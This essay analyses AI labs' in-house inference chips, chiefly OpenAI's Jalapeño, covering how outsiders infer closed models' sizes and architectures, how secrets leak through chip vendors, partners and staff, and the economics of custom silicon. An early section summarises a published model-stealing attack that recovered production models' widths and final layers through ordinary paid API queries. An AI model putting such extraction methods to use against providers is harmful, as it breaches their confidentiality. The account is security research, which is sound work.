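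Finally, a lab can write its own kernels, so the vendor supplies only the compiler, documentation and simulator. Shan and colleagues report that some of OpenAI's kernels for Jalapeño are about 3,000 lines long, and that its Gluon language gives similar low-level control over Nvidia's GPUs. Writing such kernels used to take a lot of scarce expertise, but Patel thinks AI models are now very good at it. He also says the big labs already maintain their own versions of much of the standard software. Kernels are therefore probably the easiest thing for a lab to keep secret.

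Keeping kernels secret can't hide everything from the vendor, which has to choose the tile sizes and the amount of memory long before anyone can run a kernel on the finished chip. It also makes faults harder to fix. If a kernel fails only when a matrix has a particular width, the lab has to reveal that width or find the fault without the vendor's help.

### What outsiders can find out

Hiding a fact from a vendor is pointless if anyone with an account can measure it. In 2024 outsiders could measure at least one such fact, a model's width, exactly. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used ordinary paid queries to recover the widths of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, 1,024 and 2,048, and extracted the whole last layer of both models for less than $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, spending $200 on one version and $800 on another,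 and estimated that extracting those models' last layers would have cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the width of gpt-3.5-turbo and asked them not to publish it.

OpenAI and Google responded by changing their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it beyond the last layer. They also showed that a provider can fake the result by making a 768-wide GPT-2 model look 1,024 wide. Their work is good evidence that small details of an interface can expose a model's dimensions, but it doesn't show that the attack would work on a 2026 model.

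Outsiders have since had to rely on less direct clues. Epoch AI estimated the sizes of several closed models from their speed and price, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. GPT-4o produced 100 to 150 tokens per second at $10 per million tokens, which suggested that it was much smaller than the original GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion weights.

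Such estimates are rough because an outsider knows the speed but not the bandwidth. When OpenAI demonstrated an internal model on Jalapeño at 1.2 milliseconds per token, a group of 8 chips could have read at most 148 gigabytes in that time, or about 300 billion four-bit weights. A group of 32 could have read nearly 1.2 trillion. An outsider who didn't know how many chips were used could conclude only that the model's active parameters were below one of these very loose limits. The vendor in the invented example also knew the bandwidth, so it got a definite answer.

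Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, says that estimates of a model's size from its price and speed are uncertain by a factor of two or more, and tries to avoid this by testing how many obscure facts the model knows. A fact such as the founding year of a minor university can't be worked out from other facts, so the model has to store it in its weights. Li tested 93 open models of known size on about 1,300 questions and found that having ten times as many weights raised a model's score by about 16 percentage points. Li used this relationship to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion weights, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15 trillion.

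These estimates are fragile, since a five-point difference in the score on that line doubles the estimated size. The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion weights. Benjamin and Lawrence re-ran the analysis and found that the code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. After they corrected for both, the estimate fell to 1.5 trillion. They don't believe that figure either. They think the idea behind the method is sound, but that the change suggests the method isn't yet reliable. Refusals also distort the results. Li's current figures put Claude Opus 4.8 at about a quarter the size of Opus 4.5, probably because the newer model declines to answer more often.

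One public statement allows a rough check of Li's estimates. Elon Musk said that xAI's Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. That implies 3 trillion for each of the older models, and Li's estimates of 2.1 and 2.0 trillion are about a third lower. An error of that size is respectable for a method that uses only quiz questions, but too large for designing a chip. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) takes a related approach, using how well a model continues well-known texts to set a lower limit on its size. The results suggest that some developers' models grow a lot from one generation to the next, while others stay below a fixed size.

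Prices may also contain information about the KV cache. Google charges about 50% more for Gemini once the context exceeds 200,000 tokens. The Dwarkesh Podcast's study notes for Pope's lecture explain this as the point where reading the cache begins to take longer than the arithmetic. If so, the two times are equal at 200,000 tokens, and

cache bytes per token = 2 × active parameters / (operations per byte × context length)

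where "operations per byte" is the chip's arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth. With 100 billion active parameters and a chip that does 600 operations per byte, the result is about 1.7 kilobytes. Podcast Digest's *How GPT-5, Claude, and Gemini are actually trained and served*, a summary of the lecture, gives Pope's own figure as about 2 kilobytes. But the 100 billion is a guess, and on a chip with the TPU 8i's ratio the same formula gives about half as much. Google may also have chosen 200,000 for commercial reasons.

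Response times are better evidence of a model's architecture than prices. In 2026 Epoch AI sent 262 requests of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens to four models and measured how long each took to start answering. With full attention, in which every token attends to all earlier ones, part of this delay grows with the square of the prompt's length. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that part was about 7.5 of 18 seconds at 850,000 tokens. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, it was indistinguishable from zero. Opus 5 looked similar to Sonnet, but its timings were too noisy to confirm this.

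Epoch AI concludes that the two companies have made very different architectural choices for long contexts, and that Claude relies much less on full attention. A competitor could run the same test in an afternoon and learn which family of methods to look at, though not the size of the cache or which more efficient alternative to full attention Anthropic uses.

None of these techniques reveals the number of experts, the size of their matrices or the number format of a current closed model. Outsiders can estimate the total size to within a factor of about three and sometimes identify the general type of attention. These estimates are enough to set broad memory targets but not to match a matrix unit to a model.

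### Current models and future ones

Some facts about a released model therefore stay secret only until someone runs the right test. Outsiders can also detect changes between minor versions. Epoch AI repeated its measurements on GPT-6.1 Sol and found that the part of the delay that grows with the square of the prompt's length was 59% smaller than in GPT-6 Sol. The newer model was slower to start on short prompts and faster on the longest ones. OpenAI might have changed the attention method or only the serving software, but a competitor would know that something had changed and where to look.

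Future models matter most to a chip designer, and nobody outside the lab can send queries to a model that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI had a concept for its Jalapeño chip in late 2024 and will start volume production in 2027. Even a vendor that knew every dimension of OpenAI's 2024 models would have been designing for models that were out of date by the time the chip arrived. It would have needed to know what OpenAI expected to build two or three years later.

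Labs' plans for future models sometimes become public. DeepSeek's kernel code exposed an unreleased model, and Musk announced the size of one. A finished chip can also be a clue, as when Shan and colleagues connected Jalapeño's large network with models of 10 to 20 trillion weights. But such clues tend to come late or concern only size, and they don't include the results of a lab's experiments.

A roadmap is also less certain than a specification. Patel says that people at the labs know which research bets they are making, but not what architecture they will be using in a year. A vendor that received the roadmap might therefore build for an idea that later failed. The roadmap would still be valuable to a competitor, because knowing that another lab had made a method work would justify spending more on it. For example, a competitor that had learned in 2024 how far DeepSeek would shrink its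 KV cache would have known that the problem was solvable, even without learning how DeepSeek did it.

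## Who learns a lab's secrets, and does an in-house chip keep them?

Before a lab shows a chip vendor its plans, it normally asks the vendor to sign a confidentiality agreement, promising not to pass on what it learns and to use it only for agreed purposes. This gives the lab a good legal claim if someone at the vendor emails the lab's roadmap to a competitor. It helps much less when the vendor's engineers are influenced by what they remember. An architect who knows that a large customer is moving to sparser models will have that in mind when deciding how fast the next chip's network should be, even if other customers will buy that chip too.

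The lab would also struggle to prove a breach. US trade-secret law lets a company use an idea it worked out independently, and engineers working on the same bottleneck often find the same solution. If a vendor's next chip suited the lab's unreleased attention method, the vendor could say, perhaps truthfully, that its own engineers had anticipated the trend.

Some customers may respond by telling vendors less. In the blog post *OpenAI Trumps Nvidia* (2025), sravps7 says that hardware teams start designing about three years ahead, and that customers hesitate to show them future models, either because the models don't exist yet or because the customers want to protect their intellectual property. The hardware team then has to guess from what its colleagues know about customers' current work. One pseudonymous post is weak evidence of how common this is, but economists have studied the underlying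 problem for decades.

### Arrow's paradox

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, by the economist Kenneth Arrow (1962), describes a paradox in the sale of information. A buyer doesn't know what information is worth until he has it, but by then he has acquired it for nothing. Perfect property rights would solve this, because the seller could show the information and still charge for its use. Arrow thought the law could provide only partial protection. Using information productively reveals at least some of it, people take it with them when they change jobs, and it is very hard to define a piece of information sharply enough to distinguish it from similar ones.

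A lab that wants to buy a chip from a vendor has a similar problem, even though it isn't selling information. Suppose it wants the vendor to add circuits for a new attention method. The vendor will want to know whether the method works before spending chip area on it, and the lab can show this only by sharing its experiments. If the vendor then decides against the circuits, the lab has given away its results without getting the chip it wanted.

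Arrow also said that a buyer who can't inspect information may judge it by the average value of similar information in the past. A start-up that had heard many confident forecasts from customers might reasonably have discounted OpenAI's, which would help explain why some of the chip companies in Greg Brockman's story didn't listen.

Another of Arrow's examples shows why hiding the exact dimensions of a model may not be enough. Someone discovers through elaborate tests that a certain metal resists heat. Another inventor hears of this and tests chemically related metals, benefiting from the discovery without ever using the first metal. In the same way, a vendor that learns a lab has made a more efficient kind of attention work can plan for that whole family of methods without copying the lab's version.

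The owner of a secret can avoid all this by being the only one to use it, but Arrow noted that the owner may not be able to exploit the information as well as others could. A lab that wants to use its secret alone has to design its own chip, and it may be worse at that than Nvidia.

### When firms share a contractor

*Outsourcing, Information Leakage and Consulting Firms* (Baccara, 2005) presents a mathematical model of companies that fear leaks through a shared contractor. Each company chooses how much to invest in technology that lowers its costs. It can also do a task itself or give it to a contractor, who then learns the technology. Before production ends, the contractor may sell the technology to competitors, or it may leak to them by accident. The outcome depends on how well contractors control what they know.

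| Contractors' control over information | What companies do | What happens to the information |
|---|---|---|
| None | Some invest and never outsource, and the rest outsource and don't invest | It spills out, so nobody can sell it |
| Partial | Companies share a contractor | One contractor becomes the only seller |
| Full | All invest and outsource | Nobody buys it |

The middle row has only one seller, even though many contractors compete for the original task. Baccara's explanation is that competing sellers would push down the price of information, so more rivals would buy it. A company with good technology therefore prefers a contractor that is already the only seller. With full control, companies expect such a contractor to charge so much for other companies' technology that they would rather develop their own. The published version, *Outsourcing, information leakage, and consulting firms*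 (2007), has the same split between advanced companies that never outsource and less advanced ones that always do.

That split resembles a market in which the leading labs design their own chips and everyone else buys GPUs. Baccara compares the split to the computer industry of the 1980s and early 1990s, when Apple avoided outsourcing and PC makers relied on it heavily. But the leading labs still rent and buy most of their chips, so they act as if their suppliers have at least some control over information. The model also assumes that the task is the same for every company and that an in-house team is a real alternative to a contractor, but until recently few labs could have designed a competitive accelerator.

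Some evidence suggests that fear of leaks affects what companies in other industries outsource. Baccara cites Azoulay's finding that drug companies were more likely to outsource clinical trials that mainly involved collecting data and to keep in-house those that required more knowledge. In Mayer's study of the IT industry, companies used subcontractors less often when a project involved information the subcontractor could exploit. Neither study shows how often leaks happen.

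### When should a company own the asset?

A company with a secret can contract with suppliers or bring their work in-house. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, Teece argues that contracts work well when the innovation is hard to copy and many suppliers can provide what it needs. Ownership makes more sense when others can easily copy the innovation and it depends on scarce equipment or skills that are specialised to it.

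Teece warns that a partner may fail to deliver, or may imitate the technology and compete. A company that contracts for something it should have built may have "nurtured an imitator better able to serve the market". Building something it should have contracted for ties up a lot of money for little strategic benefit, and can leave the company worse off than contracting would have.

By Teece's first condition, a model architecture is well protected from the public but poorly from suppliers. A lab can sell a model's answers without showing how it produces them, and outsiders can measure only some features of the architecture. But a competent rival that learned the details could copy them much more easily than a factory.

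The answer is less clear for the second condition. A GPU isn't specialised to any one lab, which is a reason to buy one. But only a few companies sell good accelerators, and a lab can't easily switch between them during a shortage. Jalapeño isn't very specialised either, if Shan and colleagues are right that it is a general inference chip. Ownership would matter more for a chip that ran only OpenAI's kind of model well. And even a lab that designs its own chip depends on other companies for the scarcest assets in the business, advanced factories and HBM production.

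A customer can also get a specialised product without owning the supplier. When Apple wanted to build the LaserWriter, an early laser printer, Canon supplied parts from its copiers after Apple promised to pay for a certain number. A lab could reduce a chip vendor's risk with a similar commitment, but the vendor would still learn what the lab wanted.

### One customer's request in every customer's chip

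A chip vendor can pass on a lab's secret without sharing any documents if it adds a feature the lab requested to its next standard chip, because every customer then gets that feature. The vendor may not think of this as a leak, since its job is to turn customers' requests into products.

A hypothetical lab has a new attention method that lets it produce 10% more tokens than its rivals on standard chips. With specialized circuits, it would produce 30% more.

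| The lab's choice | The lab's output | Rivals' output | The lab's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the method secret and use standard chips | 110 | 100 | 10% |
| Tell a vendor, which adds the circuits for everyone | 130 | 130, once rivals adopt the method | None |
| Put the circuits in an in-house chip | 130 | 100 | 30% |

Telling the vendor raises the lab's output by 18%, from 110 to 130, but the lab eventually loses its lead. A lab that is very short of capacity might accept this, while one in a price war probably wouldn't. The in-house chip looks best because the example assumes that it is as good as the vendor's in every other way. If it were 20% worse, the lab's output would fall to 104, below the 110 it would get by keeping the method secret and buying standard chips.

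A leak through a chip is also slow, and by the time the chip ships, rivals may have found the method themselves. Rivals can learn from new circuits which operations now run more efficiently, but not how to train a good model that uses them. The lab therefore loses most when its idea is hard to find, easy to use once known, and still useful several years later.

DeepSeek had a problem with scaling factors on Nvidia's Hopper chips, and Nvidia now sells the chips that solve it, Blackwell, to everyone, not just to the customer that needed the fix. DeepSeek made its requests in public, so they gave away no secret. But if a closed lab had made the same request in private, Nvidia would still have sold the solution to everyone, and the lab might never have known whether Nvidia had acted on its request or on someone else's.

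### Vendors with interests in the race

Nvidia sells chips to competing labs and also invests in several of them. *Why Nvidia bankrolls its rivals* (Axios, 2026) cites research by the data company PitchBook that ranks Nvidia as the largest corporate venture investor in AI by deal value. According to PitchBook, Nvidia doesn't care which lab wins as long as they all buy its GPUs. Axios also cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia is involved in proposed partnerships and financing worth more than $750 billion, though only part of that would put Nvidia's own money at risk.

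If PitchBook is right, Nvidia has little reason to pass one lab's secret to a favoured rival. But it has a strong reason to make every lab's models run well on its chips, and so to build one lab's good idea into the chips it sells to all of them, which would also erase the leading lab's advantage.

Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of up to $250 billion for an OpenAI data-centre project, according to the Wall Street Journal, whose report Axios relayed. Under such a guarantee, Nvidia would lose money if OpenAI couldn't repay the debt, so it would have more reason to protect OpenAI's position. OpenAI's competitors might then be more careful about what they tell Nvidia.

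Nvidia also trains its own language models, called Nemotron. The programme began in 2021, according to Big Technology, and has produced models as large as the 253-billion-weight Nemotron Ultra, which uses elements of Meta's Llama. Nvidia's Kari Briski told the publication that the company has to understand how to train and run such models at scale because this informs how it designs its GPUs, storage and networking. She said Nvidia isn't trying to build artificial general intelligence and leaves that to its customers.

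With Nemotron, Nvidia can test an architecture itself instead of asking a lab whether it works, so it depends less on its customers' secrets. But Nemotron also makes a breach harder to prove, because if a lab complained that a new GPU contained its idea, Nvidia could point to its own research. And because Nvidia publishes the models and their training data, anything from a customer that ended up in Nemotron would become public. Briski's assurance is about Nvidia's ambitions, and ideas can spread regardless of those ambitions.

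Google and Amazon have a more direct conflict of interest, since they supply chips to Anthropic and also train models that compete with Claude. OpenAI similarly agreed in 2025 to run services on Google's cloud, and in February 2026 it said it planned to buy 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium capacity, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI in return.

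Nvidia can use what it learns from a lab to improve its next chip, but Google could also use it to improve its next model. Google and Amazon both design the chips and run the data centres, so even without looking at a customer's data, they know how many chips a job uses, how much the chips communicate and when the customer needs more. A customer whose model runs slowly may also have to show the supplier's engineers a kernel or a trace, which can reveal nearly the whole architecture. OpenAI plans to use Amazon's Trainium even though it now has its own chip, which suggests that these risks don't outweigh its need for more chips.

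### Is discretion good business?

The obvious reply is that a vendor that couldn't keep secrets would soon run out of customers, and the amounts of money involved make this persuasive. McKay, in *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips*, puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at about $50 billion, of which about $35 billion goes on chips at Nvidia's prices. Few secrets could be worth as much to a vendor as an order of that size. If a vendor did leak one, other labs would also stop sharing their plans with it, which would make its next chip worse.

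However, the threat to leave is weaker when a lab has few alternatives, and OpenAI needs every chip it can get. An in-house chip therefore helps even if it reveals as much as a merchant chip would, because it gives the lab another option.

Reputation also prevents some leaks better than others. A vendor that handed over a customer's files would be in obvious trouble, but less blatant leaks can become normal. Baccara gives the example of management consultants, who collect information from their clients, remove the names and sell the result as "best practices". The clients know this and hire them anyway, and Baccara doubts that concern for reputation fully explains why. Clients presumably expect to learn from one another. A lagging lab would gladly make the same bargain with a chip vendor, but the leading lab has less to gain from it.

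Baccara's model even implies that a contractor wouldn't want perfect control over its information, because every company would then develop its own technology and buy none from the contractor. This result applies only imperfectly to Nvidia, which makes its money from chips and would profit if all its customers invested heavily in models. But it gives reason to doubt that secrecy is always in a supplier's interest.

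A merchant vendor can assign each customer's work to a separate team with separate files, which should prevent the most careless leaks. But whoever decides which features go into the next standard chip still needs to know what all the large customers want. An implementation partner has an advantage here because it makes a separate chip for each customer, so it can keep their work much more separate.

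### Broadcom and the rest of the supply chain

A lab that designs its own chip still relies on this network of suppliers. It no longer has to tell Nvidia what it wants in an inference chip, but it has to show much of the design to other companies. For Jalapeño, the division of work implies roughly the following.

| Company | What it needs to see | Its other customers or interests |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, the implementation partner | The circuits, their speed and power targets, and the links between chips | Google and Meta, among others |
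| HBM supplier, probably Samsung | Memory capacity, speed and order volumes | Reported talks with Anthropic about making its chip |
| TSMC, the foundry | The finished layout and the number of wafers | Nvidia and most other designers of advanced chips |
| Celestica, the rack builder | Chips per rack, power, cooling and cabling | Other data-centre customers |
| Suppliers of design software | Usually only what engineers send them when a tool fails | Most chip designers |
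| Data-centre hosts, including Microsoft | Power use, delivery schedules and network connections | Microsoft has its own models and chips |

Broadcom learns the most, because it helps design chips for several competing companies. According to McKay, it was already working with its fifth customer for custom accelerators when OpenAI announced their partnership in October 2025. The Machine Behind AI, an online guide to the industry, lists Broadcom as the design partner for Google's TPUs, Meta's MTIA chips and OpenAI's chip. It lists Marvell as the partner for both Amazon and Microsoft, so a lab that left Broadcom might well share its next partner with a competitor too.

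Broadcom has to know the chip's circuits to turn a design into a physical layout. The circuits reveal the size of the matrix units, the number formats, the memory layout and how many chips the lab wants to connect, but not how many layers or experts a model has, because those are in the software. Broadcom could work out that OpenAI expects to use four-bit numbers and large groups of chips, but it would learn little about how the next model was trained or why it worked.

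Broadcom also has less use for such facts than Google would, because it has no leading chatbot to improve and its business is making different chips for different customers. But it carries experience from one customer to the next. Google was already a partner while Broadcom was developing the packaging and networking that Jalapeño needed, so OpenAI benefited from what Broadcom had learned with other customers. Something Broadcom learned from Jalapeño will probably help Google too.

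There is little evidence about Broadcom's discretion, and it is mixed. In September 2025 its chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors about a large order without naming the customer, but people familiar with the matter identified it as OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). Those people may not have worked at Broadcom, and a customer's name is much less sensitive than a model's architecture. A year later Tan told analysts how many gigawatts of chips Broadcom expected OpenAI to deploy in 2028. A listed supplier has to explain its prospects to investors, and those depend partly on a very large customer's plans.

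TSMC and Samsung learn less about models than Broadcom does. An engineer with TSMC's layout could in principle reconstruct the circuits, but would then know no more than Broadcom does. Samsung's position is more awkward because it may supply memory for OpenAI's chip while it discusses manufacturing one for Anthropic, as Axios reported in July. It could compare the two labs' memory plans, which give a rough idea of the scale of their models.

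Co-design and confidentiality, the two arguments for an in-house chip, are in tension. A lab that fits its chip closely to one model builds that model's dimensions into the circuits, so everyone who works on the circuits can learn those dimensions. Jalapeño reveals little about OpenAI's models partly because it suits so many other models. A chip with the exact matrix size and memory capacity that one unreleased model needs might run that model more efficiently, but Broadcom and TSMC would see those numbers more than a year before the chip was in use.

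### What Microsoft can see

Microsoft is the largest exception to OpenAI's secrecy, because its contracts give it rights to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft (2025) said in January 2025 that these rights covered OpenAI's intellectual property, "inclusive of model and infrastructure", for use in products such as its assistant Copilot.

Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in October 2025. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research results now end in 2030 at the latest. OpenAI said this research category doesn't include model architecture, model weights, inference code, fine-tuning code, or anything related to data-centre hardware and software. Microsoft kept its rights to all of these and gave up only its rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware.

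Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed in November 2025 that the rights extended to chips. When Dylan Patel asked him on the Dwarkesh Podcast how much access Microsoft had to OpenAI's chip programme, he answered, "All of it." He added that Microsoft had also given OpenAI a lot of intellectual property when they built supercomputers together. He said Microsoft would first build what OpenAI had designed for OpenAI's own use, and "then we'll extend it". Nusca (2025), in *Microsoft will use OpenAI custom chip effort to inform its own*, took this to mean that Microsoft would apply lessons from OpenAI's chip programme to its own chips.

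Jalapeño taped out in the same month, so by Nadella's account Microsoft had access to the programme when the design was finished. Microsoft's engineers may not have used that access to study the circuits. But if they did, and used OpenAI's ideas in a Maia chip, Microsoft could offer that chip to its cloud customers, and OpenAI's competitors could then benefit from ideas that OpenAI had kept out of Nvidia's standard products.

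Microsoft's current rights to OpenAI's chip designs are less clear, because the companies changed their agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would keep a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property "for models and products" through 2032, but that the licence would no longer be exclusive. This lets OpenAI license its technology to others and doesn't reduce what Microsoft can see. The announcement doesn't mention chip designs, so Microsoft may have lost its rights to them, or the companies may count them under another heading. The companies said they would keep working together on "next-generation silicon".

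Microsoft has also become more of a competitor to OpenAI. At its Build conference in 2026 it presented seven of its own models, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. The most prominent, MAI-Thinking-1, is a sparse mixture of experts that uses about 35 billion weights per token. Microsoft says it trained the model from scratch, without using the outputs of anyone else's models. If so, it did not copy OpenAI's answers. Engineers who knew OpenAI's architecture could still have applied what they learned from it, though nothing in these statements indicates that they did.

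Microsoft has rights to the architecture of OpenAI's models whatever chip they run on, so an in-house chip can't hide the architecture from Microsoft, one of the companies best able to use it. Anthropic has no such agreement with Microsoft, and would have to work out separately what its own investors and cloud suppliers may see.

### People, patents and conference talks

Arrow's point about people changing jobs applies to both sides. Richard Ho of OpenAI previously helped build several generations of Google's TPU, according to Optica's *Richard Ho*. Before that, he worked on Anton, a line of supercomputers for simulating molecules. OpenAI hired him because he knew how to build accelerators, and nobody can fully separate that skill from what he learned at Google.

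TechInsights points out that Jalapeño's matrix unit belongs to the same broad family as the TPU's. Engineers have known about such grids since the 1970s, and Google has published a lot about its own, so the similarity isn't a sign that anything improper happened. It does show how hard it would be to separate general experience from a former employer's secret.

An in-house programme creates more people whose departure could hurt the lab. A chip architect at OpenAI can talk to its researchers every day and may know far more about the lab than an architect at Nvidia, who may know a little about what many labs want. California courts generally won't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The lab can forbid its engineers to take documents, but they will still remember which ideas failed, and that alone could save a competitor months.

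OpenAI has itself disclosed some of the chip's design. TechInsights used OpenAI's patents, which protect an invention only in exchange for a public description, to work out how the matrix unit operates. OpenAI then explained the architecture at Hot Chips and let Shan and colleagues into its laboratories. In the interview with Lorica, Ho also discussed later generations of the chip and their memory.

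OpenAI has good reasons to be this open, since it has to recruit engineers, reassure investors and persuade suppliers to make what it will need. According to Converge Digest, Ho told an industry forum on optical networking that OpenAI would like the data that can cross each millimetre of a chip package's edge to double every two to three years. OpenAI is also a founding member of a group drafting a standard for optical links. Standards only work if several companies adopt them, so OpenAI has to tell its competitors what it wants from the network.

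These disclosures reveal much more about the chip than about the models. OpenAI seems to have decided that it can explain how Jalapeño moves data without giving away much about the models it will run. That is probably right for a general chip. The decision also suggests that OpenAI considers the chip's architecture a less valuable secret than its models.

### What a court can catch

Trade-secret law is well suited to cases like the US prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer accused of stealing confidential files about Google's AI chips and the systems built around them. Ding had access to the designs as an employee, not as a supplier. Designing chips in-house did not protect Google from this risk, and it created the files that prosecutors said Ding took.

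Investigators can trace copied files. But if a vendor adds a circuit that several customers might have asked for, the only evidence may be the minutes of a design meeting, which may accurately list several reasons for the decision. Court cases are therefore a poor guide to how often secrets spread through products. A lab that suspected a vendor would also have to describe its secret precisely in order to sue, and it might still need that vendor as a supplier.

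### What stays in the lab

What matters is how many companies learn something, how much each learns and how likely it is to reach a rival. In the simplest form,

expected loss = sum, over all companies, of (chance that the information reaches a rival × loss if it does)

Suppose, for illustration, that the lab would lose 100 if a rival learned its whole roadmap, that the circuits of a general chip would be worth 10 to the rival, and that any company has a 5% chance of leaking what it knows.

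| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| A merchant vendor knows the roadmap | 5% × 100 | 5 |
| Five suppliers see a general in-house chip | 5 × 5% × 10 | 2.5 |
| Five suppliers see a chip fitted closely to one model, worth 20 to a rival | 5 × 5% × 20 | 5 |
| Five suppliers see a general in-house chip, and a merchant vendor still knows the roadmap | 2.5 + 5 | 7.5 |

A partner with full rights to the lab's architecture, as Microsoft has with OpenAI, would add another 5 to every row. The real numbers are unknown, and a small change in them would change the order of the rows. But the example shows that an in-house chip can reduce the danger even though more companies work on it, because each of them sees circuits rather than the lab's plans. The lab can lose that benefit by building too much of one model into the chip or by continuing to brief a merchant vendor.

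OpenAI will probably have to continue some of that briefing, because it needs Nvidia's next training chips to suit the models it plans to build. It can keep its inference kernels and serving methods to itself, but a model's width and its number of experts are the same in training as in inference.

An in-house chip better protects the features that OpenAI builds into the hardware. OpenAI isn't selling Jalapeño to anyone else, so a competitor that learns of a useful circuit from a conference talk can't order the chip. It has to wait for a vendor to offer something similar or spend years building its own. OpenAI's researchers can also tell its chip designers why they expect a method to work, and which alternatives failed, without that information leaving the company, because Broadcom needs only the resulting circuits.

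## What does an in-house chip cost, and when does it pay?

A lab that designs its own chip pays for the design once, however many chips it orders, but pays for manufacturing, memory and packaging with every chip. It recovers the cost of the design only if each chip is cheaper than merchant hardware that does the same work. At the scale OpenAI plans, the design is a small part of the total cost, and paying for the chips has been harder.

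### The price of a design

The lab's fixed costs include its design team, design software, licensed circuit blocks and its partner's engineering work. Before production it also needs a set of masks, the patterned plates that lithography machines use to print circuits on silicon. A set costs tens of millions of dollars for an advanced process, and a revised chip needs new masks for at least some of its layers. The lab must also write much of the software that Nvidia would otherwise supply.

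OpenAI hasn't published what Jalapeño cost to develop. In February 2025, Reuters cited an industry estimate of up to $500 million for one version of such a chip, with more for the software and equipment around it. TechSpot's summary of the Reuters story contrasted OpenAI's team of 40 with the hundreds of engineers at Microsoft, Google and Meta. OpenAI probably needed more than 40 people, though AI tools may since have reduced the engineering work. A team of 200 would add $200 million a year, assuming each person costs $1 million a year, including pay in shares.

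These costs also recur. OpenAI and Broadcom plan the next version for 2028 and a new one every year after that, according to Quartz (2026). Later designs can reuse parts of earlier ones, but each generation has to recover the cost of its own masks and engineering before the next replaces it.

### Nvidia's margin and Broadcom's

Most of the saving on each chip comes from paying a smaller profit to the supplier. A supplier's gross margin is the share of the price that remains after the direct cost of making the product, so

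price = cost to make / (1 − gross margin)

Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make. At a gross margin of 75%, close to what Nvidia has reported company-wide in recent years, it sells for $40,000. At a 60% margin it sells for $25,000, or $15,000 less.

The 60% is an assumption, because Broadcom doesn't publish its margin on OpenAI's chips. Shan and colleagues say only that Broadcom's margins are lower than Nvidia's "though still high". In a Reuters interview that The Standard published, Hock Tan said Broadcom earns a lower margin on custom chips than on some other products, such as network switches. He said this is because AI chips contain large amounts of HBM, which Broadcom buys from SK Hynix and Samsung.

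Expensive memory can lower a supplier's percentage margin without lowering its profit in dollars. If memory prices raised the cost of the chip from $10,000 to $12,500 and Broadcom still earned $15,000 per chip, the price would be $27,500 and the margin about 55%. A merchant vendor that kept its 75% margin would have to raise its price from $40,000 to $50,000. The lab would then save $22,500 per chip instead of $15,000, so a rise in memory prices can strengthen the case for an in-house chip.

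### The break-even point

The number of chips a lab must install to recover its fixed costs is

break-even = fixed cost / saving per chip for equal work

Suppose the fixed cost is $1 billion, half for the design, which is Reuters' upper figure, and half for software and equipment. If the lab saves $15,000 per chip, it breaks even at about 67,000 chips. At Shan and colleagues' figure of 1.25 kilowatts per chip, including hosts, those chips need about 83 megawatts.

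That is less than the 100 megawatts OpenAI wants to reach soon after its first deployment. In June 2026 Tan said that an earlier projection of 1.3 gigawatts for 2027 might be conservative, according to Quartz. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, 1.3 gigawatts is enough to power about a million chips, so a $1 billion design would add less than $1,000 to the cost of each.

The condition "for equal work" matters more than the fixed cost. If one in-house chip replaces one merchant chip, the saving is the difference in price. But if a new merchant chip does 25% more work for the same $40,000, the in-house chip replaces only 0.8 of it, which is worth $32,000, and the saving falls to $7,000. The table also includes a one-year delay, which costs $200 million in salaries.

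| Case | Fixed cost | Saving per chip | Break-even | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | $1.0 billion | $15,000 | 67,000 chips | 83 MW |
| One year late | $1.2 billion | $15,000 | 80,000 chips | 100 MW |
| Merchant chip does 25% more work | $1.0 billion | $7,000 | 143,000 chips | 179 MW |
| Both | $1.2 billion | $7,000 | 171,000 chips | 214 MW |
| Merchant chip does 60% more work | $1.0 billion | None | Never | – |

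A delay would hurt these figures mainly because merchant chips keep improving in the meantime. If the merchant chip improved by 60%, the saving would disappear and the lab would lose the $1 billion. If it improved by more than that, the lab would also lose money on every in-house chip it had already promised to buy.

A delay can also leave a data centre empty. If the buildings, cooling and power equipment for one gigawatt cost $15 billion and last 15 years, each idle year wastes $1 billion, as much as the entire chip design costs. The lab can avoid this by installing merchant chips, if the site suits them and the vendor has some to sell.

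Some designs fail outright, and Shan and colleagues observe that first-generation chips generally aren't competitive. If a lab expected only half of its designs to succeed, each success would also have to cover the cost of one failure, and the break-even would double to about 133,000 chips. Those chips would need only about 170 megawatts, which OpenAI can afford but a much smaller lab could not.

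### Does Jalapeño halve the cost?

Tan is the source of a widely repeated claim that Jalapeño halves the cost of serving a model. On the day OpenAI unveiled the chip, Quartz reported Tan as saying that early samples showed savings of roughly 50% compared with "typical" AI GPUs. Quartz doesn't name the interview, but it may have been with Bloomberg, since Quartz also quotes Tan speaking to Bloomberg that day. The claim isn't in the Reuters interview in The Standard, where Tan said only that Jalapeño was as good as Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Google's TPUs.

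It is unclear from Tan's claim which GPUs count as typical and whether the saving is in the price of the chips or the cost of a token. The two savings can differ a lot, because the cost of a token also includes the cost of the data centre.

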